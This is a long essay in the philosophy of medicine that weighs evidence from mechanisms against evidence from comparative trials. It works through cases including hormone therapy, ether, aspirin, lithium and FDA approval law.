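### Whether mechanistic studies are too weak to include

Critics of EBM+ often argue that it adds poor evidence to good. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) list several problems with using knowledge of mechanisms to predict effects in new settings. This knowledge is often incomplete, it may not apply outside the laboratory, and mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. Even so, they think researchers can and should use such knowledge after dealing with these problems.

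Jones and colleagues reply that ranking "mechanistic studies" below trials is a category error, because the term does not name a study design and some trials are mechanistic studies. They also point out that reviewers already have tools for rating bias in many kinds of study, including test-tube experiments. Other kinds, such as simulations of how individuals behave, may need new tools.

The point about categories is a good argument against hierarchies that rank all mechanistic studies equally low. It does not answer the worry about incompleteness, since a tool for rating bias assesses only the studies that researchers have done. The better reply is that EBM+ also requires evidence of a correlation, which guards against masking.

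### Whether more judgements leave more room for bias

An EBM+ review requires more judgements than a review of trials, and a reviewer who wants a particular answer could skew any of them. Auker-Howlett (2020), in *Evidence evaluation and the epistemology of causality in medicine*, defends EBM+ but concedes that this is a real worry for any method that involves subjective choices. He suggests using formal models of belief to limit the influence of those choices, and giving reviewers more detailed guidance.

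Jones and colleagues reply that reviewers who must consider all the relevant studies have less opportunity to pick the convenient ones. They also suggest that restricting a review to trials is a kind of cherry-picking. This is a little unfair, since someone who decides in advance to include only trials isn't choosing studies by their results. And a reviewer who must include every study can still decide how much weight to give each one.

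They also argue that EBM+ sets a higher bar because it requires confidence that further research will not overturn the claim, whereas orthodox reviewers may call a treatment effective once the confidence interval for its average effect excludes zero. But orthodox reviewers who use GRADE also rate the quality of the evidence, so the two approaches differ less than this argument suggests.

The best evidence on this point comes from IARC, which some epidemiologists have accused of producing too many false positives. Jones and colleagues cite a 2015 reply by Pearce and colleagues, who found that IARC had classed the vast majority of the exposures it evaluated as neither established nor probable causes of cancer. This shows that a body can consider mechanisms without classing everything it examines as a cause, though not that IARC was right about the exposures it did class as causes.

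Andreoletti and Teira make a related objection in a 2019 paper that Jones and colleagues discuss. They distinguish rules, such as "approve the drug if two randomised trials are positive", from standards, which call for deliberation about whether the evidence is good enough. They argue that rules are harder to game because they leave less discretion, and that standards take more work to apply and are harder to protect from outside pressure.

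IARC's fixed table leaves little room to influence the result once the subgroups have submitted their grades, and permanent staff help successive working groups use terms like "limited" consistently. But the grades still depend on judgement, so the subgroups can instead come under pressure while they are grading the evidence.

Companies can also game rules. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of a positive result in each trial. A company that runs two trials will satisfy the two-trial rule 0.25% of the time. A company that runs ten and submits the best two will satisfy it nearly 9% of the time. A regulator can insist on seeing all ten, but then it needs either another rule or some judgement about how much the failures matter.

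### Whether industry would benefit

Howick's most serious charge is that EBM+ would help drug companies. In a 2019 paper that Jones and colleagues quote, he calls its proposals "music to the ears of industry", because a company could seek approval by showing that its drug improves an intermediate measurement, as encainide and flecainide did. He also complains that EBM+ does not address financial conflicts of interest. Bennett Holman similarly calls it a "friction-free" account, meaning that it describes how people should reason without accounting for the commercial pressures on them.

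In theory, EBM+ would not have treated it as established that those drugs saved lives. Until CAST, nobody had good evidence that taking them was correlated with survival, so the causal claim would have had a low status however persuasive the mechanism seemed. But regulators do not always wait until a claim is established. If they were willing to approve drugs whose benefits were merely arguable, a company could gain from telling a good story about a mechanism, as critics say happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

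Jones and colleagues also reply that mechanistic studies may be less prone to financial bias, because they are more likely to be free of industry funding. They cite two works for this claim, including Fugh-Berman's 2013 article *How basic scientists help the pharmaceutical industry market drugs*, whose title suggests that companies can use laboratory research even when they haven't paid for it.

They also point to IARC's safeguards: it publishes its experts' declared interests before each meeting and lets outsiders observe. These are sensible measures that a drug regulator could copy, but IARC's experience may not apply to drug approval. Companies that follow IARC's work usually don't welcome evidence that their product causes cancer, whereas a company seeking approval for a drug usually welcomes evidence that the drug causes an improvement.

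### Whether the method gives better answers

Most of these replies show only that EBM+ need not be especially prone to bias, which leaves open whether it is more accurate than orthodox review. Jones and colleagues think it probably is, because its reviewers have more information, but they acknowledge that this has yet to be shown across a range of cases. Auker-Howlett tried the procedure in a systematic review of mechanistic studies and concluded that it was feasible, which is a weaker result than showing that it is more accurate.

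A direct test of EBM+ would use old medical questions that later trials have answered. One team would apply EBM+ to the evidence available before those trials, another would review only the comparative studies in that evidence, and the organisers would check both teams' verdicts against the trial results. It would be hard to find reviewers who didn't already know the answers.

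## The case that comparative studies can be enough

Many doctors and epidemiologists welcome knowledge of a mechanism but don't think a causal claim requires it. They think a large, well-run trial is enough once other teams have repeated it. They argue partly from the design of trials and partly from how often people have been wrong about mechanisms.

### The argument from design

Suppose patients who took a new drug recovered more often than patients who did not. If the comparison comes from a good trial, explanations other than the drug's effect are improbable.

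Randomisation deals with confounders, and double-blinding deals with unequal care. Auker-Howlett explains that double-blinding also keeps patients on the placebo from finding out and treating themselves with something else, and that the placebo lets researchers subtract any benefit patients get merely from receiving treatment. Randomisation also excludes reverse causation, because patients' later health could not have influenced who took the drug when chance decided it.

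Replication reduces the risk that a result is due to chance. A useless drug has about a 2.5% probability of producing a statistically significant benefit in any one trial, but only about a 1 in 64,000 probability of doing so in all of three independent trials. Replication protects much less against bias, since three teams that measure recovery in the same faulty way can all get the same wrong result. Replicated results are therefore most convincing when the trials differ in their staff, methods and funding.

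If the rival explanations are all improbable, the one left is that the drug works, even if nobody knows how. A trial measures the net result of everything the drug does in the body, including effects that no one has discovered, so gaps in biological knowledge do not make the measurement wrong.

### What a randomised trial estimates

Statisticians make the argument more exact with the idea of potential outcomes. Each patient has two of them: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Count recovery as 1 and failure to recover as 0. The average effect of the treatment is then

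average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over everyone in the population. In words, it is the recovery rate if everyone had the treatment minus the recovery rate if no one did.

Researchers can never observe both outcomes in the same patient. If they could, they might find that 1,000 patients with some infection divide up like this:

| Type of patient | Number | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated |
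|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Helped by the drug | 250 | Yes | No |
| Harmed by the drug | 50 | No | Yes |
| Recovers neither way | 400 | No | No |

With everyone treated, 550 would recover. With no one treated, 350 would. The average effect is 20 percentage points.

Now suppose doctors choose whom to treat, and tend to pick the sickest. Of the 500 patients they treat, 50 would recover with or without the drug, 125 would recover only with it, 25 would recover only without it, and 300 would not recover either way. So 175 of the treated patients recover, or 35%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 275 recover, or 55%. The drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, although it actually raises it by 20.

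A coin toss prevents this because a patient's type cannot influence how the coin lands. Each group will contain about half of every type, so about 55% of the treated group and 35% of the untreated group will recover. The treated patients' outcomes are a random sample of everyone's Y(1), and the untreated patients' outcomes are a random sample of everyone's Y(0). The difference between the two recovery rates therefore estimates the average effect, even though nobody knows any patient's type. This assumes that researchers follow up every patient and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The second assumption would be false for many vaccines.

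Neither the definition nor the estimate involves a mechanism. If the average effect is 20 percentage points, at least 20% of patients would recover with the drug but not without it. That seems to be enough to say that the drug causes recovery in this population.

The average does leave out how the drug's effects vary between patients. A trial would give the same result if the drug helped 200 patients and harmed none as it would if the drug helped 250 and harmed 50. Rocca and Anjum (2020), in *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health*, argue that trials are informative about causes only in combination with other methods, because a causal claim is about what a treatment is disposed to do and in combination with which other factors. They give the example of cetuximab, an antibody against bowel cancer. It does not slow the disease in patients whose tumours have a mutation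 in a protein called KRAS, and laboratory work helped to explain why. An oncologist would want to know this, but the claim that cetuximab slows some patients' cancers does not depend on it.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, have a different concern: they accept that the framework's methods are useful for particular problems, but object to making a restricted version of it the only approach in their field. Their objection does not affect the argument about drug trials, where the framework fits best, but it suggests that the argument may be less persuasive about causes that nobody could assign at random.

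### Why Howick distrusts reasoning from mechanisms

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) argues that tightly controlled comparative studies often establish causation by themselves, and that reasoning from mechanisms is less reliable than philosophers have assumed.

One of his examples is hormone replacement therapy. A study published in 1987 compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and followed them for ten years or more. The women on oestrogen seemed less likely to die of any cause except cancer, and other observational studies gave similar results. Researchers also had a plausible mechanism, in which oestrogen improves blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely. The two kinds of evidence agreed, and doctors prescribed the treatment widely. In 2002, a large randomised trial of oestrogen combined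 with progestin suggested that it raised the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer.

Howick admits that it would be circular to assume the trial was right simply because it was a trial. But there was an independent sign that something was wrong with the earlier comparisons, because women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormone tablets don't protect anyone from murder, so the two groups of women must have differed in other ways. This inference does rely on a belief about mechanisms, that the tablets have no way of preventing murder, but nobody needs a laboratory study to know that.

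Howick thinks mechanistic reasoning fails mainly because the relevant mechanisms are hard to identify and because it is hard to predict what they will do when a doctor intervenes. He illustrates the first problem with a standard chart of human metabolism, the process every swallowed drug has to go through. The chart comes with 49 explanatory notes, and according to several of them, biochemists don't know how a step works. For the second problem, he cites a 2006 list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. Sildenafil's makers were disappointed with it as a cardiovascular drug, but found that it caused erections and sold it as Viagra.

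A mechanism can fail in many patients even when each step is reliable. If a drug works through four steps, and each succeeds in 90% of patients in whom the previous one did, the whole chain succeeds in only about 66%. To predict the drug's overall effect, researchers also have to include the effects of any other chains it sets off, some of them harmful. Howick points out that they can't assume these chains are independent of one another.

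Such mistakes are hard to notice because a diagram of a mechanism can look complete even when it leaves other mechanisms out. It might show a drug blocking an enzyme, the enzyme's product falling and the patient improving. Solomon points out, in the passage that Jones and colleagues quote, that there are further mechanisms underneath each step, that others may come in between the steps, and that an unrelated one may take over part of the machinery. A trial report at least gives the number of patients and how many dropped out, so a reader can judge roughly how far to trust it, whereas a diagram has no comparable figure for the pathways that nobody has found.

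Auker-Howlett gives the usual reply that defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis want comparative evidence as well as a mechanism. But that reply relies on the comparison to correct the account of the mechanism, which is close to Howick's point.

### When Howick accepts it

Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence in evidence-based medicine on two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients, and established how those mechanisms behave under treatment. Second, they must explicitly account for the mechanisms being complex and working only some of the time.

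Howick's example is goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Researchers already had strong evidence that radioactive iodine shrinks large goitres and rarely causes serious harm. Anyone who understands breathing can infer that a patient with a less obstructed windpipe will breathe more easily. Researchers nevertheless ran a clinical study, published in 2008, and found that the treatment improved breathing. Howick questions whether the study was ethically justified. The drugs in CAST would have failed his first condition at the step from fewer extra heartbeats to fewer deaths.

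Howick thinks the goitre case also counts against the Russo-Williamson thesis, because here the mechanism was enough without a direct comparison of breathing. A defender of the thesis might read the case more narrowly, since comparative studies had already shown that the treatment shrinks goitres and is reasonably safe. Only the final step, from smaller goitres to easier breathing, relied on mechanics, and that step was very simple. If Solomon is right that people can seldom tell when an account of a mechanism is complete, few other cases will meet Howick's conditions as clearly.

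### Broadbent on goals and methods

Broadbent concedes more to the other side than Howick does. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, he suggests that a general causal claim is best understood as a claim that a mechanism exists. On this reading, "smoking causes lung cancer" means that some mechanism linking the two is responsible for the association between them. If so, no causal claim in epidemiology is true without a mechanism. But Broadbent denies that anyone must find the mechanism before being justified in making the claim. He sees finding it as a goal of research, and thinks it is a mistake to make it a precondition for every causal claim.

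His everyday example is raki, a clear Turkish spirit that goes cloudy when someone adds water. Turks knew that the water caused the cloudiness for centuries before anyone could explain it, and it would be absurd to say they didn't.

He also argues that a general requirement to find mechanisms would make causal knowledge impossible. Suppose researchers may not claim that A causes B until they have found the steps in between. Each step is also a causal claim, so it needs a mechanism too. The researchers will either reach a causal relation with no discoverable mechanism, which they may not assert, or keep looking indefinitely. Either way, they may never claim that A causes B. This argument refutes a requirement to identify mechanisms at every level, but the Russo-Williamson thesis does not impose that requirement.

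Broadbent's historical argument is more damaging to Russo and Williamson. In the 1840s the Viennese doctor Ignaz Semmelweis compared two maternity wards and concluded that medical students were giving women childbed fever with their contaminated hands. When staff disinfected their hands, deaths fell. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, and it gained acceptance only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. Russo and Williamson therefore cite the episode as support. Broadbent replies that if they are only describing what doctors did, their claim sets no standard for anyone now. If they are saying what doctors should have done, it implies that doctors would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis today if nobody had discovered germs, however many hospitals had repeated his result. Howick reaches the same conclusion and adds that mothers and babies died because doctors waited for a mechanism.

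Semmelweis thought the mechanism was decaying animal matter getting into the blood and making it decay as well. Modern doctors reject that theory but still find his evidence convincing, so their confidence in the evidence cannot depend on the theory.

Telling researchers to look for mechanisms also gives them no method for finding new ones. They tend to favour the mechanisms they already know, as Semmelweis's critics did when they blamed disease on bad air. Even a correct mechanism can mislead. Stomach acid does help to produce ulcers, but detailed knowledge of its role did not lead anyone to *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes many of them. Doctors initially doubted the bacterial explanation because they thought bacteria could not survive in so much acid.

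Broadbent still thinks a claim with no remotely plausible mechanism remains tentative. He also accepts that knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge how widely a result applies and foresee side effects.

### The reply that a trial is evidence of a mechanism

Williamson's concession about very good comparative studies is also a reply to all these arguments. If a strong trial can also establish that some mechanism exists, then cases where trials alone were enough are consistent with the Russo-Williamson thesis. In correspondence with Howick, he made a similar point and suggested that they were talking at cross-purposes.

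Howick objected that he could not see how a trial provides evidence of a mechanism unless one first infers that the treatment works and then adds that anything that works must have a mechanism. That would be circular if the mechanism were supposed to support the inference that the treatment works. Williamson can avoid this circularity because he infers the mechanism by eliminating rival explanations, before he concludes which variable is the cause. This inference is legitimate, but it uses the same evidence Howick would use and reaches the same conclusion.

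Suppose trials make it 97% probable that a drug causes recovery. If the drug does cause recovery, a mechanism exists, so the existence of a mechanism must be at least 97% probable too. Any well-supported causal claim would therefore meet a requirement to show that a mechanism exists, and critics can reasonably call that requirement trivial. Auker-Howlett, who defends the thesis, admits that someone could accept it on these terms and still review only clinical studies, though that person would keep "to the letter, but not the spirit" of the view.

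His treatment of Semmelweis shows this drawback. He argues that the comparisons between the wards were themselves evidence of a mechanism, and should have outweighed the bad-air theory, which seemed to rule one out. This conclusion is sensible, but Howick and Broadbent reach it too, and the thesis no longer gives any reason to have waited for germ theory.

The same arithmetic supports the defenders in some cases. If a mechanism must exist for the causal claim to be true, the claim can never be more probable than the existence of a mechanism. Where established science makes any mechanism very unlikely, a positive trial will not be enough. Their usual example is the trial of prayers said years after the patients' illness. Howick agrees that readers may weigh such background knowledge, but thinks they could also reject the result by examining the trial itself. Deaths, the main outcome, did not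 differ significantly. The typical hospital stay differed by only one day, and it is unclear whether the investigators had chosen that outcome in advance. These criticisms are fair, but readers might not have looked so hard for them if the trial had tested an antibiotic.

The two sides disagree in practice about trials that are good but flawed. Auker-Howlett describes a comparison of two treatments for hepatitis C. One combined ribavirin with standard interferon, and the other combined it with peginterferon, which stays in the body longer. On his account, trials established that patients on peginterferon did better, but poor randomisation and a lack of blinding left some room for confounding. Laboratory and other mechanistic studies explained why peginterferon should work better. He and Wilde conclude that only the trials and the mechanistic studies together justified calling it the more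 effective treatment. Auker-Howlett acknowledges that an orthodox reviewer could say that, strictly, nobody should have recommended it on that evidence.

His general argument is that randomisation has no special status, because its value lies in ruling out rival explanations and establishing a mechanism can do that too. I think this is the defenders' strongest argument, though Solomon's worry applies here as well. Researchers know how proper randomisation deals with confounders they have never heard of, but they seldom know how much is missing from their account of a mechanism.

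### Small, short, missing and conflicting trials

The argument from design applies only to good trials, and many medical questions have none. Some trials are too small. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%. A trial with 200 patients in each group would detect this only about one time in ten at the usual 5% significance level, and researchers would need about 3,200 in each group to detect it four times in five. A significant result from the small trial could also mislead, because the death rates would have to differ by more than five percentage points to reach significance. Any significant benefit it found would therefore be well over twice the true one.

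If a trial is short, evidence about the drug's long-term effects may never exist. Once investigators have announced a benefit after one year and offered the drug to everyone, no untreated group remains for comparison at ten years. Researchers might find signs of a slow harm in animals or tissue, but they could not reliably estimate from these how many patients would suffer it.

For many suspected causes, such as industrial pollutants, a trial would be unethical. Broadbent notes that Richard Doll and Richard Peto still argued in 1981 that careful analysis of epidemiological evidence could identify many environmental causes of cancer without anyone knowing the mechanisms. Observational researchers can sometimes rule out a particular rival explanation with a well-chosen comparison. Auker-Howlett gives the example of heart disease, which was less common in Japan than in the United States. Researchers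 suspected diet, but Japanese people might have had protective genes. So they compared Japanese people eating a Japanese diet in Japan with Japanese people eating an American diet in the United States, and found more deaths from heart disease in the second group. This made the genetic explanation much less likely without using any mechanism. It did not rule out the other changes that come with emigrating, as randomisation would tend to do.

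When good studies conflict, counting them or ranking them by design may not explain why. After the hormone trial of 2002, some researchers proposed that the treatment protects women who take it in their fifties but not older women, who made up a larger share of the trial than of the earlier studies. Howick reports that many people question this, and says that even if it is true, the trial was enough to show likely harm in women over 60. A trial of only younger women could test the proposal without settling how the hormones work. But researchers first have to suspect that age matters, and they may well do so because of what they know about ageing arteries.

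## Drugs whose effects were established before their mechanism

Ether, aspirin and lithium came into use long before anyone could explain how they work. Critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis can use such drugs as counterexamples, because doctors seem to have known that they worked while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism. A defender can reply that doctors lacked only the details and had good reason to believe that some mechanism existed. To judge between these positions, we need to know what comparisons doctors had made when they became confident in each drug, and what they then believed about how it worked.

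### Anaesthetics

The American dentist William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846. Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins (2010) describe surgery before anaesthetics as "a traumatic and barbaric affair" in *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*. Patients who breathed enough ether lay still while the surgeon cut, and woke up afterwards.

Surgeons could establish that ether makes patients unconscious without a randomised trial, because they already knew what happened when they cut into a conscious patient and could see the difference within minutes. Suppose that one patient in ten would have fainted and stayed unconscious for the whole operation without ether, which is surely an overestimate. The chance of this happening with ten patients in a row would be one in ten billion. The effect also begins when the patient breathes the vapour and wears off after they stop, so a confounder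 would have to come and go with the ether every time.

Suggestion was a more serious rival explanation for ether's effect, since a few surgeons in the 1840s were already operating on patients under mesmerism, a forerunner of hypnosis. The size of the effect could not rule out suggestion, but ether also works on animals, which have no expectations about it.

A large, immediate effect can make a trial unnecessary, but only for the claim that the drug has that effect. Surgeons could see that ether made people unconscious, but they could not tell by watching one patient at a time whether it was safer than chloroform or caused harm years later, because those differences could be small or slow to appear.

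Theories about the mechanism came later. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil tend to be more potent, which suggested that they work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. According to *From molecule to oblivion*, researchers presumed for about a century after Morton that anaesthetics acted on membrane fats throughout the brain.

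Good evidence supported the theory, but *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* describes two findings that count against it. Some anaesthetics come in mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in potency. Other chemicals closely resemble anaesthetics in structure and solubility but barely anaesthetise.

Most researchers now think that anaesthetics act on proteins in nerve cells. *Serotonin and beyond* identifies the GABA-A receptor, through which the brain chemical GABA makes nerve cells less active, as the main target of the injected anaesthetics propofol and etomidate. Researchers still don't completely understand how inhaled anaesthetics work. The 2025 review *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* also leaves open which of the many known targets matter most.

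Surgeons relied on anaesthetics for about fifty years without a developed theory of how they worked, and then for decades with a largely mistaken one. But they had a rough idea of the mechanism from the beginning. Patients inhaled the vapour, so it entered through the lungs, and their loss of consciousness pointed to an effect on the brain. Because patients recovered, the drug was evidently not destroying whatever it acted on. Surgeons learned most of this from the same observations that showed them ether worked.

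### Aspirin

Bayer began selling aspirin, a modified form of salicylic acid, in 1899, when doctors already used related drugs against fever and pain. The early evidence was weaker for aspirin than for ether, because headaches and fevers go away by themselves. Still, doctors and patients could see what happened with and without the drug on many occasions, and in the 1950s researchers compared it with placebo.

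Vane and Botting (2003) write that before 1971 little was known about how aspirin worked. Pharmacologists knew that it relieved pain differently from opiates such as morphine, and that its effect on inflammation differed in kind and size from that of steroids. They had therefore ruled out two mechanisms but had not found the right one.

In 1971 John Vane proposed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to inflammation, pain and fever. Aspirin does this by inhibiting an enzyme now called cyclooxygenase.

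*Prostaglandins and the mechanism of analgesia produced by aspirin-like drugs* (Ferreira, Moncada and Vane, 1997) reports that two years after Vane's discovery, nobody had clearly established what prostaglandins had to do with pain. They did not hurt when researchers applied them to the base of a blister, though they did when injected. So researchers knew that aspirin blocked the enzyme that makes prostaglandins before they knew why blocking it would relieve pain.

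Doctors who prescribed encainide knew that it suppressed extra heartbeats but not whether this would save lives. With aspirin, however, people had already observed the outcome they cared about, so not knowing how it worked gave them no reason to doubt that it relieved pain.

### Lithium

Lithium is the clearest case, because doctors began using it for reasons that turned out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, many doctors thought that excess uric acid caused many illnesses, including mania and depression. Lithium dissolves uric acid in a laboratory dish. According to Fountoulakis (2025), in *The Rise of a Legend*, the Danish doctor Carl Lange therefore recommended it for recurring depression in 1886, at doses close to modern ones, and reported good results. By about 1900, psychiatrists had rejected the theory and stopped using lithium.

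The Australian psychiatrist John Cade came back to lithium while looking for the cause of mania. He suspected that the illness came from too much of some normal body product, and injected patients' urine into guinea pigs to look for it. He also wanted to test uric acid, but it dissolves poorly in water, so he used its lithium salt. The lithium seemed to protect the animals from another chemical in urine and to make them calm. Schioldann, in *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*, quotes Cade's admission that sluggish guinea pigs might seem to have little to do with agitated patients.

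Fountoulakis argues that Cade's guinea pigs were probably showing early signs of lithium poisoning. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, suggests that they moved less because the injections caused painful ulcers. He calls Cade's theories "completely false" and his discovery "a comedy of errors".

Cade nevertheless gave lithium to ten patients with mania, and all of them improved. One had been manic in hospital for five years. He recovered, stopped taking the drug, became manic again and recovered within two weeks of restarting it. Charles Noack and Edward Trautner then treated a larger group in Melbourne. In Denmark, Schou, Juel-Nielsen and colleagues (1954), in *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts*, reported the first controlled study. Mogens Schou later worked with Poul Baastrup on whether lithium also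 prevents new episodes. Fountoulakis describes the comparisons, which became stricter over two decades:

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cade, 1949 | 10 patients with mania, before and after lithium | All improved, and five went home | No control group |
| Noack and Trautner, 1951 | 100 patients, more than 30 with acute mania | All but one of the patients with mania improved | No control group |
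| Schou and colleagues, 1954 | Lithium or placebo, alternating every two weeks | Lithium reduced mania | Only some patients were properly randomised |
| Baastrup and Schou, 1967 | The same patients before and during treatment | Relapses fell from one every 8 months to one every 60–85 months | No control group |
| Baastrup, Schou and colleagues, 1970 | Lithium or placebo, double-blind | Lithium prevented relapses | Needed confirmation by other studies |

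Comparisons like the one from 1967 can mislead even when the result looks overwhelming, because people tend to start a preventive treatment after an unusually bad period, and many of them would then have had fewer episodes anyway. Two London psychiatrists, Aubrey Lewis and Michael Shepherd, called lithium's preventive effect a myth. Fountoulakis thinks they were wrong about the drug but probably right about the methods. They objected that Schou lacked a rigorous control group, not that he lacked a mechanism, and better comparisons eventually settled the dispute.

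Researchers still don't know how lithium works. Belmaker reviews three leading theories. According to one, lithium blocks the action of cyclic AMP, a chemical that carries signals inside cells, but this effect depended heavily on how much magnesium was in the test tube. According to another, lithium works by inhibiting an enzyme called GSK-3, but it does this only at concentrations near the top of the therapeutic range or above it.

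The most influential theory of how lithium works was that it reduces the brain's supply of inositol, a substance that nerve cells use in signalling. Several kinds of evidence supported it. At concentrations found in treated patients, lithium inhibits an enzyme that makes inositol. Giving rodents inositol reversed some of lithium's behavioural effects, and mice bred without the enzyme behaved like mice given lithium. But in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that ebselen, another drug that inhibits the enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests.

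An EBM+ reviewer who looked at this evidence before 2020 would have found that independent methods gave the same answer, and might have graded the mechanism highly. Belmaker also notes that in every period since the 1960s, researchers have found that lithium affects whichever biochemical system they were then studying. This illustrates Solomon's worry, because lithium affects so much of the body's chemistry that researchers can nearly always find a plausible mechanism for it.

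### Whether doctors already knew that a mechanism existed

These histories show that doctors can establish what a drug does without identifying its mechanism. They are compatible with Williamson's version of the thesis, which requires researchers to establish only that some mechanism exists. Surgeons using ether could infer that one existed almost immediately. Doctors using aspirin could also draw on their experience of similar drugs.

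Lithium is a harder case for the thesis. Noack and Trautner measured the drug in patients' blood, which showed that it was getting into the body, but nobody had good evidence of how it affected mood. Cade's animal experiments seemed to provide some, but they were misleading. The case for lithium in 1970 would have been just as strong if psychiatrists had ignored everything Cade believed about urine. Their reason to believe that a mechanism existed came almost entirely from clinical comparisons.

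Williamson's concession about good comparisons covers this case, but if so, the requirement for a mechanism did not help anyone decide whether lithium worked. A weaker version of the thesis, such as the one Donald Gillies defends, may fit the case better. Psychiatrists knew that swallowed chemicals can affect the mind, so established science did not make lithium's effect incredible, unlike the claimed effect of prayers said years after an illness.

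The nineteenth-century episode also shows a drawback of tying a treatment too closely to a theory. Psychiatrists were right to reject the uric acid theory of depression, but the theory's failure was not evidence that Lange's patients had failed to improve. Lange had no control group, so psychiatrists also had little reason to believe his results. With a controlled comparison in the 1890s, they could have learned whether to keep the drug when they dropped the theory.

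### What "safely" leaves out

People who defend the use of AI systems that nobody can fully explain sometimes point out that doctors used aspirin for decades without understanding how it worked. Those decades of use don't show that it was used safely. Doctors established that aspirin and other such drugs had the effects they wanted, but they took much longer to discover some of the other effects.

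Lithium's dangers became obvious early. In the late 1940s people with heart disease or high blood pressure used lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and *Lithium orotate* records that several died before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned these products. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. It would have helped to know that the kidneys retain more lithium when a person eats little salt, because people who use a salt substitute are usually trying to eat less of it. Doctors could have studied this mechanism, which concerns how the body gets rid of lithium, without knowing how the drug affects mania.

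Measuring lithium in the blood made treatment much safer. Noack and Trautner watched their 100 patients for symptoms, checked their blood levels and lowered the dose when necessary, so none died or suffered serious poisoning. They found a workable range by observation. Harms that develop slowly took longer to find, and Belmaker reports growing concern about what many years of lithium do to the kidneys and parathyroid glands.

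People missed some of aspirin's harms and benefits for much longer, and knowing its mechanism would have helped reveal some more than others. Some prostaglandins protect the stomach, according to DrugBank's summary of Vane and Botting's paper. Anyone who had known in 1899 that aspirin blocks them could have predicted that it would damage the stomach lining. Doctors had already seen the damage by 1938, when they looked into patients' stomachs with a gastroscope.

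Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the liver and makes the brain swell, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Around 1980, American researchers found that children with the syndrome were much more likely to have taken aspirin than children who had similar infections but didn't develop the syndrome. Health authorities then warned parents against giving children aspirin, and the syndrome became very rare.

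Researchers had known about cyclooxygenase for nearly a decade by then, but this had not alerted them to the danger of Reye's syndrome, and how aspirin contributes to the syndrome is still uncertain. Doctors were no more likely to discover the danger through ordinary practice, because the children had taken aspirin for an infection, and a doctor would naturally blame the infection when they became worse.

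Aspirin's largest missed effect was that it helps prevent heart attacks and some strokes, by making platelets, the blood cells that start clots, less likely to stick together. Researchers reported the effect on platelets in the late 1960s, shortly before Vane explained how aspirin works. In ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, 9.4% of those on aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those who did not receive it. A doctor who gave aspirin to 100 such patients would have prevented two or three deaths on average, far too few to notice.

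Knowing the mechanism might have prompted a trial of aspirin sooner, but Vane's discovery was not enough to explain the benefit. Aspirin affects platelets mainly by stopping them from making thromboxane, which nobody identified until 1975. Even with that knowledge, researchers would have needed a trial to find out whether the benefit of fewer clots outweighed the harm of more bleeding.

Nearly 180 years after Morton's demonstration, studies still conflict on whether anaesthetics damage or protect the developing brain, according to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*. The review describes knowledge of the mechanism as critical to making sense of these findings. That may be right, but parents will also want to know how children who had anaesthetics compare with similar children who did not.

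### Approval without a known mechanism

American law requires evidence that a drug works but not an explanation of how it works. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, as a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw recounts. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA must refuse a new drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. The statute defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has that effect. FDA may accept one such clinical investigation with confirmatory evidence.

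The statute's other grounds for refusal include inadequate safety tests, poor manufacturing and a misleading label, but not ignorance of the mechanism. CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a copy of the federal regulation, states that clinical studies are meant to distinguish a drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation. These are the rival explanations that the argument from design is meant to exclude.

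The law leaves some room for mechanistic evidence. The statute does not define confirmatory evidence, so a company with one good trial could support it with laboratory evidence about how its drug works, but the company would still need the trial.

The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) directs manufacturers to describe a drug's established mechanism on the label or state that it is unknown, and to avoid speculative claims about untested mechanisms. For example, an American lithium label on DrugCentral lists lithium's mood-stabilising mechanism as unknown.

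The FDA's drug approval rules are hard to reconcile with a requirement to identify mechanisms, but they are compatible with the weaker form of the Russo-Williamson thesis. However, a legal standard for selling a drug need not match a philosopher's standard for establishing that it works. The FDA can approve a drug and later withdraw approval if new evidence changes its verdict.

### Semaglutide and the optic nerve

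Regulators can also accept that a drug causes harm before anyone has settled how. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, treats diabetes and obesity by imitating a natural hormone that increases insulin release and reduces appetite. In June 2025 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the drug can very rarely cause non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), an eye condition that can lead to vision loss.

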